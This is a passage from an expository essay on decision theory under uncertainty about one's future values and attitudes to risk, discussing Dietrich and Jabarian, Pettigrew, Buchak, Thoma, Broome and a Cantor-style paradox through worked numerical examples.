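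- Standard Expectationalism evaluates the whole act by each valuation and averages the results.
- Ex-Post Expectationalism takes every combination of an outcome and a valuation, and averages the value of that outcome by that valuation.
- Ex-Ante Expectationalism merges both kinds of uncertainty into one lottery over amounts of value, evaluates that lottery by each valuation, and averages the results.
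- Reverse Expectationalism forms such a lottery separately for each outcome, so that only the uncertainty about values remains in it. It then averages over valuations and outcomes.

"Ex ante" means before the uncertainty is resolved, and "ex post" means after. Dietrich and Jabarian compare the theories on two options, using two equally probable, risk-averse valuations. Option 1 is sure to produce an outcome worth 4 on one valuation and 0 on the other. Option 2 has an even chance of producing an outcome worth 4 on both valuations or one worth 0 on both. They suppose that an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth only 1 on each valuation, as it would be with R(p) = p². The table gives their results, followed by those for the posting abroad.

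| | Option 1 | Option 2 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Ex-Post | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Ex-Ante | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Reverse | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 5 |

The Standard theory penalises risk about the world but not risk about values. It therefore favours B before the agent learns the location and A afterwards, because learning the location removes the only risk that the theory penalises.

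The Ex-Ante and Reverse theories also favour B, but they do so consistently. Even when the agent knows that the posting is in the city, A has an even chance of being worth 12 or 0 to her. Both theories value that chance at 4.5, the average of 6 by u1 and 3 by u2, so she still refuses. Someone who is attracted to B because of the risk of ending up with the wrong values can use either theory to defend that choice.

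But the Reverse and Ex-Post theories can both violate Unanimity. Option 2 is worth 1 by both valuations, so a sure outcome worth 1.5 by both is better. Yet the Reverse theory values Option 2 at 2 and therefore chooses it over the sure outcome. The Ex-Post theory makes the same choice for the same reason.

Suppose that u1 and u2 both have R(p) = p². Under u1, act C offers an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 2.5, and under u2 it is worth 2.5 for sure. Act D is worth 2.4 for sure under both, so both rank C higher. The Ex-Ante theory merges the possibilities for C into one lottery, with a quarter chance of 0, a half chance of 2.5 and a quarter chance of 10. That lottery is worth (¾)² × 2.5 + (¼)² × 7.5 = 1.875, so the theory favours D.

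Only the Standard theory, of the four theories, always respects Unanimity, because if every valuation gives one act a higher number than another, so does the average. But the Standard theory can violate Dominance in the coarser states, which the Ex-Post theory always respects.

The fine-graining formula belongs with the Ex-Post theory, since it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of a refined state. It gives A a value of 6 and does not violate Dominance. Schulz's formula, like the Standard theory, evaluates the whole act with each utility function and then averages the results. But it uses ordinary expected utility, so it also gives A a value of 6. The violation occurs only if the agent uses u2 to decide how to treat the risk as well as how to rank the outcomes.

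Fine-graining makes values part of states, so that states determine utilities. Dietrich and Jabarian worry that this would undermine decision theory's separation between what an agent believes and what she values.

They also prove that the four theories, and every other theory in the general class they define, agree if and only if the agent is certain that value is of "von Neumann–Morgenstern type", meaning that the value of an act is the expected value of its outcome. In the example of the posting, all these theories would put A at 6 if the agent would also be risk-neutral with u2. The Standard and Ex-Post theories would then not conflict, and so neither would Unanimity and Dominance. The agent who applies her own R(p) = p² to two risk-neutral functions is not a counterexample to the theorem, because she does not maximize expected value in any of these senses.

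Whether anyone whose preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms must meet this condition depends on what the utility numbers measure. Suppose that strength of desire is a real quantity, as Pettigrew thinks, and that someone chooses between gambles by maximizing the expected square root of that strength. She satisfies every axiom. Yet she is indifferent between an even chance of desires of strength 16 or 0 and a sure desire of strength 4, although the gamble's expected strength is 8. Harsanyi would say that the square root is her utility in the proper sense. The economist Amartya Sen objected that such a number is only one of many numerical representations of a person's ranking. Dietrich and Jabarian side with Sen, and they doubt that many people, if any, are certain that value is of the required type.

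### From moral theories to future values

Much of this work concerns an agent who wonders which values are correct. Dietrich and Jabarian note that an agent who does not know her future values faces a problem of the same form. Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used an "original position", in which someone chooses without knowing who in society she will be or what she will value. Harsanyi argued that she should maximize expected utility, while Rawls argued for the option with the best worst case. If we replace the people she might be with the functions u1 and u2, she faces the same problem as the agent with the job offer.

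Harsanyi's theorem about this position does not rule out the conflict over the posting. The theorem assumes that everyone's preferences, including the chooser's, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and someone with u2 and R(p) = p² violates one of them, Independence.

The analogy is weaker for attitudes to risk. If a moral theory condemns a gamble, someone who thinks the theory may be true has a reason not to take it. But the agent's later self will live with the gamble's result once the uncertainty is over. If she accepts the posting and acquires u2, she will value her life at 12 or 0, never at 3. The 3 reflects how sensible she would then consider the gamble, given what she knew when she took it. An agent who only wants a life that she will value has little reason to count the 3, and the Ex-Post theory suits her well. She has more reason to count it if she also wants to be able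 to defend her choice to her later self.

Nissan-Rozen's diagnosis also applies to future values. If we rescale u2 by multiplying every number under it by more than 1.4, or by less than about 0.71, A's average is no longer higher than B's in both states. Someone who denies that u1 and u2 share a scale can therefore deny that A dominates B, but she must also give up averaging.

The differing treatment of risk produces this violation of Dominance, and comparability is needed only to state it. If both functions are risk-neutral, the Standard and Ex-Post theories agree on every scale. The lack of a common scale cannot be the whole explanation, because Dietrich and Jabarian assume full comparability and their theories still disagree.

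### When the outcome changes the attitude to risk

Dietrich and Jabarian treat the probability of a valuation as independent of how things turn out. Pettigrew considers a patient whose attitude to risk may depend on that. The patient arrives at a hospital unconscious, with a 25 per cent chance of having Ailment 1 and a 75 per cent chance of having Ailment 2. A doctor has to choose between two treatments, with these utilities for the patient:

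| | Ailment 1 | Ailment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Treatment 2 | 2 | 10 |

Treatment 1 has an expected utility of 7.75 and Treatment 2 has an expected utility of 8, so a risk-neutral patient would choose Treatment 2. A patient with the risk function R(p) = p² would choose Treatment 1, because they would value Treatment 1 at 7 + (¼)² × 3 = 7.1875 and Treatment 2 at 2 + (¾)² × 8 = 6.5.

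The patient's current attitude to risk is R(p) = p². It will change only if the doctor chooses Treatment 1 and the patient has Ailment 2, in which case the patient will become risk-neutral, perhaps because caution did not prevent a disappointing result. Neither treatment is better for both ailments, so Dominance does not settle the choice, and it is unclear which attitude to risk the doctor should use.

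Pettigrew's weighted average does not extend directly to this case. It averages utilities separately for each combination of treatment and ailment, whereas a risk function applies to a treatment's results across both ailments. Averaging the present and later risk functions gives p² if the patient has Ailment 1 and a function between p² and p if the patient has Ailment 2. The doctor does not know which ailment the patient has, and Pettigrew sees no non-arbitrary way to choose between the two averages.

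With Pettigrew's numbers, the choice between the two averages need not matter. If the doctor evaluates each treatment by the attitudes it would lead to, Treatment 2 is worth 6.5, while Treatment 1 is worth at least 7.1875 on either average. But if Treatment 2 were worth 4 rather than 2 with Ailment 1, its value would rise to 7.375. Treatment 1 would still be worth 7.1875 using p², but about 7.47 using the equal-weight average of p² and p. The ranking would then depend on which average the doctor used, a choice that Pettigrew considers arbitrary.

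### Minimizing complaints

Pettigrew then tries an approach that Pietro Cibinel developed for choosing on behalf of people with different attitudes to risk. Under Cibinel's Hybrid Competing Claims Model, the affected person has a legitimate complaint afterwards only if they would have chosen differently and their own choice would in fact have turned out better for them. The strength of the complaint is the amount of utility they lost.

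If the doctor chooses Treatment 1 and the patient has Ailment 2, the patient is now risk-neutral and would have chosen Treatment 2, which would have given them 10 instead of 7, so they have a complaint of strength 10 − 7 = 3. If the doctor chooses Treatment 2 and the patient has Ailment 1, the patient is still risk-averse and would have chosen Treatment 1, so their complaint has strength 10 − 2 = 8. If the doctor chooses Treatment 2 and the patient has Ailment 2, they would have preferred Treatment 1 but are better off without it, so they have no complaint.

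| Strength of complaint | Ailment 1 | Ailment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Treatment 2 | 8 | 0 |

The doctor still needs a rule for choosing between these patterns of complaint. One rule is to choose the treatment whose strongest complaint is weaker, which favours Treatment 1. Pettigrew objects that this rule ignores how likely each complaint is. It is also extremely risk-averse, so it favours the patient's more cautious possible selves when it should arbitrate between them and the risk-neutral one.

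Weighting complaints by their probabilities brings back the original disagreement. The expected strength of complaint is ¾ × 3 = 2.25 for Treatment 1 and ¼ × 8 = 2 for Treatment 2, so a risk-neutral patient would want the doctor to choose Treatment 2. To apply R(p) = p², Pettigrew counts complaints as negative utilities. Treatment 1 then has a value of −3 + (¼)² × 3 = −2.8125 and Treatment 2 a value of −8 + (¾)² × 8 = −3.5, so a risk-averse patient would want Treatment 1. The doctor therefore has to settle on an attitude to risk before using the complaints to choose a treatment, which comparing complaints was supposed to make unnecessary.

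The fine-graining formula does give an answer, since the utilities in this case do not change. It favours Treatment 2 by 8 to 7.75, but only because it treats the patient as risk-neutral, although the patient is now risk-averse and will remain so in three of the four possible situations. It would favour Treatment 2 even if the patient were certain to remain risk-averse, against the preference of every possible future self.

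Pettigrew also rejects an attempt to include attitudes to risk in the utilities, and he ends without a solution. He had previously thought that fine-graining and averaging over selves dealt with the problems that transformative experience poses for decision theory. He now thinks that changing attitudes to risk are a serious further problem, including for a conscious patient who chooses between the treatments on behalf of their own future selves. A reader of his post commented that it would be odd for a transformative experience to leave someone's attitude to risk unchanged, and that becoming a parent and moving country are well known to change it. If the reader is right, the agent with the job offer cannot treat the problem as a rare exception.

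## Redescribing outcomes to answer the Dominance objection

The agent who refuses the posting abroad violates Dominance only if "living in the city" is a single outcome, which she can deny. Living in the city and loving it differs from living there and longing for a village, and a city life that was certain from the start may differ from one she had only an even chance of getting. If outcomes include her utility function at the time, or the risk she ran, "living in the city" becomes several outcomes, and the act she chose may no longer be worse in every state. Philosophers call dividing outcomes in this way re-individuation.

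Redescribing the outcomes is less drastic than rejecting comparisons of value across theories, which is Nissan-Rozen's response in *Against Moral Hedging*. The agent can keep a common scale for u1 and u2 and say that the outcomes were badly described.

### Including the utility function or the risk

Suppose outcomes include only the agent's utility function. Then neither act in the posting case dominates the other, just as under fine-graining.

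Including the utility function in the outcomes makes more difference when the agent is certain to acquire u1 and goes abroad against her present preferences. By her present function, u0, going was worth 3 if the employer prospered and 1 if it failed, while staying was worth 5 either way. But if she stays and the employer prospers, she will wish she had gone. Once she considers this, she may value being at home with that wish at only 2, and being abroad and glad of it at 6. Staying is still better if the employer fails, but it is no longer better in every state, so she can go without violating Dominance.

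Redescribing the outcomes works only if she has those preferences. The painter who could take the pill had already considered how contented she would be counting grass and still valued that life at 1, so a longer description of the outcome gives her no reason to change that value.

Now suppose outcomes include the risk she ran. With u2 she would have the risk function R(p) = p², so she would value the posting, which is equally likely to be worth 12 or 0, at 3. Ordinary expected utility gives the same value if we halve the 12, since ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3. We can therefore say that under u2 "living in the city after an even chance of the village" is worth 6.

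| | State 1: city | State 2: village | Whole act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, by u1 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| A, by u2, risk included | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A, average | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| B, by either function | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the city, the posting (A) is now worse than staying at home (B), and in the village it is better. Overall, the posting still has a value of 4.5 and staying at home a value of 5, so the agent still refuses the posting, but she no longer violates Dominance.

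### Converting attitudes to risk into utilities

*What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes* gives the general method for an act with two possible outcomes. If p is the probability of the better one, the act's risk-weighted expected utility is (1 − R(p)) × worse + R(p) × better. Multiplying and dividing each term by the probability of its outcome gives:

REU(a) = (1 − p) × [(1 − R(p))/(1 − p) × worse] + p × [R(p)/p × better]

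This has the form of an expected utility, with the expressions in square brackets as the new utilities. When R(p) = p², the method multiplies the better outcome's utility by p and the worse outcome's by 1 + p. At even odds, it halves the better outcome's utility and increases the worse outcome's by half.

If the method worked, it would turn a change in attitude to risk into a change in utilities. Pettigrew could then apply his weighted average of different selves' utilities to the hospital patient, which he could not do before because the patient's attitude to risk changes.

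The formula applies only when one outcome is better than the other, so it does not cover B, which is worth 5 in both states. If we treated the city as the better state, B would become 2.5 there and 7.5 in the village. Treating the village as better would swap those numbers. In *Risk and Rationality*, Lara Buchak gave ties like this as a reason to think that nobody could consistently redescribe her theory as expected utility theory.

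Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* illustrates the problem with an act that has four outcomes, with utilities 3, 5, 5 and 6 and probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. With more than two outcomes, we multiply each outcome's utility by its weight in Buchak's theory and divide by its probability. The weight depends on the outcome's place in the order from worst to best. If we rank the likelier 5 below the other, it becomes 6 and the other becomes 4.5. If we rank it above the other, it becomes 5 and the other becomes 6.5.

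In earlier work, Pettigrew solved this by adding up the tied outcomes' contributions and giving those outcomes all the same new utility. In this example, both 5s become 5.5. The same method leaves B at 5, as in the table. Buchak accepts that this removes the inconsistency.

However, the new utilities are peculiar even without ties. Pettigrew compares two acts whose outcomes are equally likely, for an agent with R(p) = p²:

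| | Original utilities | New utilities | Value of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier act | 1 or 9 | 1.5 or 4.5 | 3 |
| Safer act | 4 or 5 | 6 or 2.5 | 4.25 |

The conversion raises the utility of each act's worse outcome and lowers that of its better one, whereas we would expect a cautious person to think better of outcomes that come from the safer act, and perhaps worse of those that come from the riskier one. Suppose she chooses the safer act, as she prefers, and gets the outcome originally worth 5, which is now worth 2.5. By the new utilities, she should wish she had got the outcome originally worth 4, which is now worth 6. Pettigrew concludes that people who follow Buchak's theory are not maximizing the expectation of some other kind of utility that includes their attitudes to risk.

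The posting has the same defect, but it is hard to see because u2 assigns 0 to the village. If we add 10 to every number under both functions, u2 assigns 22 to the city and 10 to the village. The conversion changes these to 11 and 15. Someone with u2, who loves cities and doesn't care for villages, would then prefer to end up in the village.

### What Dominance still rules out

If any difference at all is enough to make two outcomes distinct, an agent can explain away every violation of Dominance. In the earlier example, one contract paid £50,000 or £40,000, depending on whether the employer prospered, and an otherwise identical one paid £45,000 or £35,000. Someone who signs the worse contract could say that "£45,000 under the second contract" is a different outcome from any that the first contract offers, and that she prefers it.

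Other principles of rationality have the same problem, including Transitivity, which Nenad Filipović discusses. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. She can deny that her preferences are circular by treating "water when I could have had tea" and "water when I could have had coffee" as different outcomes. Filipović credits John Broome with noticing that, without some constraint, this kind of redescription makes the requirements of rationality vacuous.

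Buchak describes a related difficulty, which she calls the proliferation problem. If we describe outcomes as finely as possible and put no limit on their utilities, we can attribute many different utility functions, and any probabilities, to the same agent. But she argued in her book that if we describe outcomes coarsely enough to avoid this, no utilities will make a follower of her theory an expected utility maximizer. Pettigrew's treatment of ties was a response to that dilemma. It allows the fine descriptions but fixes the utilities by formula.

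Broome's own remedy, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that could justify preferring one to the other. This handles the contracts easily, because a contract's name is no reason to prefer £45,000 to £50,000. The outcomes are therefore just sums of money, and signing the worse contract violates Dominance after all.

A difference in one's own later values often passes this test. If the agent will be glad to live abroad in one outcome and sorry in the other, she has a good reason to prefer the first, even if her house and salary are the same in both. Passing the test doesn't determine how she should rank the outcomes, though. Under Broome's restriction, the painter can distinguish counting grass with enthusiasm from counting it with boredom, but she may still think both are poor ways to spend a life.

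It is harder to say whether later values matter when they affect nothing the agent will experience. The left-wing author whose will leaves everything to a health charity may die still wanting this, or wishing he could leave the money elsewhere. The charity gets the same amount in both cases. If people have reason to want their final wishes respected, these are two different outcomes. If the author reasonably regards his later views as a mistake, he may be indifferent between them. So we cannot apply the restriction here without first deciding how much later values matter, which is what the agent wanted to know.

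The restriction also requires a standard for which preferences are justified. Makins notes that some philosophers think practical rationality is purely instrumental, meaning that it concerns only how best to achieve one's ends, whatever they are. These philosophers have no obvious grounds for saying that the person with the two contracts has an unjustified taste for the second.

The risk an agent ran can be a good reason for a preference. Randell's mountaineers, for example, value a summit partly for the danger they faced on the way. But including risk in this way doesn't give us the conversion's numbers. In Pettigrew's example, both outcomes of the safer act come from the same act, at the same odds, so whatever was good or bad about running that risk is common to both and cannot justify preferring the outcome worth 4 to the one worth 5.

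Re-individuation would also excuse the two exchanges in which the agent gave up the posting, learned where it was, and bought it back, ending up 0.75 poorer. By the converted utilities, if the posting is in the city, a person with u2 values it at 12 when she buys it back knowing the location, and at 6 when she has held on to it all along. Once we average with u1 and subtract her payments, the exchanges leave her with 5.25 in either location. Without them, she would have had 3 in the city and 6 in the village. She no longer makes a sure loss, because she has supposedly paid to be rid of a risk.

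But she ends up in the same flat in the same city with the same tastes. She may be pleased that she decided with full information, and that might justify a slight preference. It hardly seems to justify doubling the value of the years she spends there.

### Buchak and Pettigrew on whose values these are

Pettigrew had a reason to want the conversion to succeed. He argued that only people who maximize expected utility are rational. If followers of Buchak's theory are maximizing the expectation of some finer-grained utility, their preferences are a special case of his own theory, and he does not have to call them irrational.

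His argument treats the value an agent gives an act as an estimate of what the act will turn out to be worth. Buchak illustrates it with two bets on a fair coin. One yields a utility of 100 on heads and 0 on tails, and the other yields the reverse. A risk-neutral agent values each bet at 50, and a cautious agent with R(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0. If we measure error by squared distance, the risk-neutral agent's total error is 50² + 50² = 5,000, and the cautious agent's is 75² + 25² = 6,250. The cautious agent's estimates are therefore worse than the risk-neutral agent's on either outcome.

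Buchak stresses that this result does not show that the cautious agent will choose a dominated act. It concerns only the combined accuracy of her estimates, since 25 is closer than 50 to the true value of whichever bet loses. It also depends on a measure of distance that gives more weight to an increase in an error when the error is already large.

If the posting will really be worth 12 or 0, Pettigrew's argument counts against the value of 3 that u2 assigns it. But if the true values are 6 and 0, then 3 is exactly their expectation. So whether a person with u2 is estimating well or badly depends on which numbers are her real utilities.

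Buchak gives a strong reason to doubt that the new ones are. Adding the same amount to every utility should change nothing, because the zero is arbitrary. Yet it changes the order in which the converted utilities rank the outcomes. Her example, with the tied outcomes combined, gives these results:

| | Worst outcome | Middle outcomes | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 3 | 5 | 6 |
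| Converted | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Original, lowered by 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Converted | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Original, lowered by 5 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Converted | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The conversion ranks the best outcome last, then in between, then first, although all three versions represent the same preferences between acts.

Buchak is willing to overlook that the first version ranks the best outcome last. A fine-grained outcome comes with a particular probability and place in an act, so its value need not reflect what the agent would choose to have for certain. The changing order is more serious, because if there is a fact about how the agent ranks the fine-grained outcomes, the new utilities cannot track it. If there is no such fact, they don't correspond to anything recognizable in her preferences.

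In Buchak's own theory, utilities, probabilities and the risk function each have a recognizable role. We can learn about an agent's utilities from the trade-offs she treats as equal, about her probabilities from which events she would rather bet on, and about her risk function from how much compensation she needs elsewhere in an act for what happens in its best event. Buchak calls the converted utility "a muddle of two of these entities".

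The arbitrary zero also affects the reply to the Dominance objection. Suppose we subtract 6 from every number under both functions. By u1, A is then worth −6 in the city and 6 in the village, and by u2 the reverse. The conversion changes the u2 numbers to 3 in the city and −9 in the village. On average, A is then worth −1.5 in both states and B is worth −1, so B dominates A. With the original zero, neither act dominated the other. The agent and her choice are the same in both cases, so we can't learn much about her from either verdict.

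For the hospital patient, moving the zero can even reverse the choice of treatment. While the patient is risk-averse, the converted utilities of Treatment 1 are 2.5 with Ailment 1 and 8.75 with Ailment 2, and those of Treatment 2 are 3.5 and 7.5. If the patient gets Treatment 1 and has Ailment 2, they become risk-neutral and value the result at its original 7. If we weight the present and later selves equally, that outcome is worth 7.875. Treatment 1 then has an expected utility of about 6.53 and Treatment 2 has 6.5, so the doctor should choose Treatment 1. But if we first add 1 to all the original utilities, Treatment 1 comes to about 7.44 and Treatment 2 to 7.5, so the doctor should choose Treatment 2.

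A defender could look for a natural zero, perhaps the point at which someone neither wants an outcome nor wants to avoid it. That would determine the numbers, but it would not explain why a person who gets the better outcome of a safe act should wish for the worse one. In a 2023 post, Pettigrew agrees with Buchak that the conversion does not give the agent's real values.

### Thoma on whether gambles can be ends

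The agent who refuses the posting may not value city life any differently when it comes about by chance, but simply dislike the gamble. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Johanna Thoma asks whether such an attitude to a gamble can be one of an agent's ends, or whether a gamble is only ever a means to its outcomes.

Thoma's subject is separability, the requirement that what happens in one state should contribute to an act's value independently of what happens in the others. Expected utility theory requires it. The best-known apparent counterexample is Allais's pair of choices, which Thoma presents as draws from 100 tickets:

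| Prize in millions of dollars | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any ticket from 1 to 89 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any ticket from 90 to 99 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| The last ticket, 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Many people choose B over A and C over D. But A and B give the same prize as each other on tickets 1 to 89, and so do C and D. On the remaining tickets, A matches C and B matches D. If only those tickets matter, anyone who chooses B should also choose D.

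A common defence is that the money does not fully describe the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million is more painful than winning nothing when one would probably have won nothing anyway. This redescription satisfies Broome's restriction, since most people would accept disappointment as a reason for a preference. Thoma cites Weber's argument that the preferences still violate separability. She adds that someone who cared only about the money could make the same choices without being obviously irrational.

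Converting attitudes to risk gives a very different explanation. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, a person with R(p) = p² makes the usual choices. In Lottery A, her converted utilities are 0 for $0, about 1.09 for $1 million and 0.2 for $5 million. So the conversion leaves the supposedly painful outcome, getting $0, at 0 and represents her as preferring $1 million to $5 million.

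Thoma then describes Frieda, who has these preferences but chooses between C and D only after learning that her ticket is one of the last eleven. She can now have a million for certain or ten chances in eleven of five million, and she takes the million. She has in effect chosen D, although she preferred C at the start and would have paid someone to bind her to it. Critics such as Peter Hammond have argued that an agent who chooses this way is irrational.

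Thoma replies that this depends on what Frieda's ends are. If her attitudes to gambles are among them, then at each point she chooses the gamble she most wants at that time, and nobody has shown that this is irrational. If only outcomes matter to her, paying the fee is a real failure, but she can avoid it without giving up her preferences. In both cases, instrumental rationality permits more than expected utility theory does.

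Thoma does not say which view of ends is right, but she warns that if attitudes to gambles count as ends, even the least controversial principles of choice under uncertainty cannot be defended as requirements of instrumental rationality. Dominance is surely one of these principles. If avoiding certain gambles is itself one of a person's ends, an act may have a better outcome in every state without serving her ends better.

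If the agent with the posting objects to the gamble for its own sake, she does not need to redescribe its outcomes, because she has already rejected Dominance. But then she cannot rely on Dominance in any choice, even where she would like to.

Her caution may instead concern only how best to pursue good outcomes. In that case it belongs in her risk function, and a life in the city is worth 12 to someone with u2 however she came to have it. She may still be able to defend staying at home by splitting the states according to her utility function, but not by claiming that chance halves the value of the city.

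### The charge of a wrong motive

A different objection applies even if the agent leaves risk out of the outcomes and includes only her utility function. According to *Uncertain preferences in rational decision*, *Is Value Under Hypothesis Value?* poses a dilemma for accounts that average over uncertain values, which might either violate plausible principles of decision theory or attribute the wrong kind of motivation to agents. In the case of the posting, averaging can violate Dominance if the agent describes outcomes without mentioning her values. If she includes her values, she can respect Dominance, but she may seem to care mainly about whether her life will match those values.

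Suppose two people are considering adoption, and both expect to value parenthood at 10. One wants to bring up a child and give it a good home. The other would be just as happy with anything else he would come to value at 10. The second person's motive seems wrong, or at least peculiar, but the fine-graining formula treats both people alike because it uses only the 10.

Philosophers make a similar distinction about moral motives. Someone who pulls a drowning baby from the water usually does it for the baby's sake. She doesn't first aim to do whatever morality requires and then notice that it requires a rescue. If she did, many people would think she cared about the wrong thing.

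Schulz replies briefly that he finds the reasoning behind his account entirely natural and not at all suggestive of an objectionable motive. That seems right for uncertainty about present preferences. When Katherine asks herself how much she wants another child, she is trying to find out how strong that desire is. The number she arrives at measures the desire, but what she desires is still a child.

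Schulz's reply is less convincing when the agent does not yet have the desire. The painter has no present desire to count grass, not even a weak one, so she cannot be trying to discover how strong it is. If the prospect of valuing counting grass at 20 moves her to take the pill, she must have some other motive, and the obvious candidate is a wish to have strongly satisfied preferences.

An agent may sometimes need a motive of this general kind. Lerner (2018) defends purely moral motivation, a concern to do what is right as such, by considering people who are trying to find out what is right. They do not yet know which features make an act right, so those features cannot motivate them. Lerner argues that if choosing to inquire is rational, the motivation behind that choice must be rational too.

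Likewise, someone who questions emigrants before accepting a job abroad may not know what she would love about living there. She can still want a life she will find worthwhile, and that seems a good motive for asking. It does not follow that the same motive could justify taking the pill, because the painter would be acquiring a new value rather than discovering anything.

The agent can also reply that a utility does not show why she wants something. Makins describes a relevant disagreement between Amartya Sen and Daniel Hausman. Sen held that people have preferences of their own and that moral commitments can lead them to act on a different ranking. Hausman held that a preference is a judgement that takes everything relevant into account, including self-interest and moral commitments. On Hausman's view, the agent's utility of 6 for being abroad and glad of it could reflect the work and the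 friends she hopes to make as well as her wish to be contented, which need not be her main reason.

This is a good defence when the number expresses her own present judgement of the whole outcome. The painter could say the same of the 3 she might give to counting grass, supposing she would love it. But the fine-graining formula replaces that 3 with the 20 from her later utility function. To get rid of the suspect motive, she has to include her later values in the description of the outcome and then judge it by her present values.

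## Outcomes that refer to the utility function that evaluates them

Including a utility function in an outcome, as in "living abroad with utility function u1", makes the definitions circular. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, so we cannot define u1 until we have a list of outcomes. But if outcomes include utility functions, we cannot list the outcomes until we have defined the utility functions.

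With only two functions, we can specify everything at once. Call them v1 and v2:

| Outcome | by v1 | by v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad with v1 | 10 | 2 |
| Abroad with v2 | 1 | 0 |
| Home with v1 | 4 | 5 |
| Home with v2 | 3 | 6 |

The names in the first column refer to the functions in the other two columns, but this creates no contradiction, whichever eight numbers we choose. The fine-graining formula uses only the four numbers (10, 4, 0 and 6) that each function assigns to outcomes in which the agent has that function. The other four represent how she would regard a life with the other values. For example, v1 assigns a slightly higher number to being at home with v1 than to being at home with v2.

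So the circularity is harmless if the agent considers only a few candidate utility functions, but it leads to a contradiction if she tries to allow for every possible one.

### Why there cannot be an outcome for every utility function

Suppose an outcome is any pair of a basic outcome (Go or Stay) and a utility function, and every assignment of numbers to outcomes counts as a utility function. If we allow only the numbers 0 and 1 for now, there are four ways to assign them to Go and Stay. Pairing those four functions with Go and Stay gives eight outcomes, but there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign 0 or 1 to eight outcomes. Those 256 functions give 512 outcomes, and the number of functions on 512 outcomes has 155 digits. However many outcomes there are, there are more utility functions on them, so the outcomes can never include a pair for every function.

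Infinitely many outcomes would not be enough either. By a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor, there are always more functions from a set to the numbers than there are members of the set, even if the set is infinite. Yet there must be at least as many outcomes as functions, because each function f has its own outcome, "abroad with f". A version of Cantor's proof shows the contradiction directly:

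1. For every function f, "abroad with f" is an outcome, and f assigns it some number.
2. Define a new function g. For every f, g assigns to "abroad with f" the number that f assigns to it, plus 1. To all other outcomes, g assigns 0.
3. Since g assigns a number to every outcome, it is one of the utility functions, and "abroad with g" is an outcome.
4. By the definition of g, the number that g assigns to "abroad with g" is one more than the number that g assigns to "abroad with g". No number is one more than itself.

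There are more utility functions than outcomes even if we count functions that differ only in their zero and unit as the same. Apart from the two constant functions, all the functions that use only the values 0 and 1 represent different preferences, and these alone outnumber the outcomes.

The function g is easy to understand as the utility function of someone who values a life abroad one unit more than the person living it does. She can value other people's lives this way, but not her own.

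A related paradox limits what players in a game can believe about one another. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, show that Ann cannot believe that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. If she does believe that his assumption is wrong, his assumption about her is right, and she should think so. If she does not, his assumption is wrong, and she should believe that it is. They conclude that any model of beliefs of a certain kind must have a "hole", and they suggest that players can think about some statements that they cannot assume. Similarly, the agent can describe g but cannot have it.

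### A value that depends on itself

The simplest valuation of this kind sets an outcome's value at b plus k times the value the agent will give it. Here b is what the outcome is worth to her apart from her attitude to it, and k is how much that attitude matters to her.

There is no circularity if the agent's later values are already settled. If the painter raised her value for counting grass from 1 to 3, supposing she would come to value it at 20, then b = 1 and k = 0.1, since 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3. She can calculate the 3 because the 20 comes from a different utility function, the one she would have after the pill.

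The circle appears when the value she will give the outcome comes from the same rule. Call that value x. Then:

x = b + kx, so x = b/(1 − k), provided that k is not 1.

Suppose the agent values life abroad at 4 for the work and the friends, and adds half of the overall value she gives it because she thinks it is good to value one's life. With b = 4 and k = 0.5, the overall value is 8, since 4 + ½ × 8 = 8. She could also find this value by starting with 4 and applying the rule repeatedly, which gives 6, then 7, then 7.5, with the results approaching 8.

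If k = 1, the equation becomes x = b + x, which has no solution unless b is 0. The function g from the proof has b = 1, so it has no solution. If b is 0, the equation is x = x, and every number is a solution. An agent whose utility function has this form cares only about how much she will value her life. She would follow her rule perfectly whether she valued it at 8 or at −8, so the rule is empty in the same way as the thesis about value under hypothesis on its trivial reading.

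Even a unique solution can be unreasonable. With b = 4 and k = 2, the only consistent value is −4. But this agent values life abroad in itself, and valuing it would make it worth more, so she seems to have no reason to think it bad. Repeated correction moves her valuation from 4 to 12 to 28, away from −4. The corrections converge only if k is between −1 and 1, so an agent who wants her values to depend on themselves should probably keep k within that range.

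### The paradox of wanting to be badly off

Philosophers have found the same equation in theories of welfare. On a simple desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants and worse when she does not, in proportion to how strongly she wants it. Fred Feldman pointed out in 2004 that this theory has a problem if someone wants her life to go badly.

Ben Bradley (2007), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, gives the example of Epimenides, who has only two desires. His desire for an apple has intensity 5 and is not satisfied, which contributes −5 to the value of his life. His other desire, with intensity 10, is that his life go badly. If this second desire is satisfied, his life is worth −5 + 10 = 5, so it goes well and the desire is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, his life is worth −5 − 10 = −15, so it goes badly and the desire is satisfied.

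The problem does not depend on the theory of welfare. Bradley reports a version by Chris Heathwood in which someone wants his frustrated desires to outweigh his satisfied ones. This version is closer to the agent's problem, because she needs to know what utility her function assigns to an outcome, whether or not utility measures how well her life goes.

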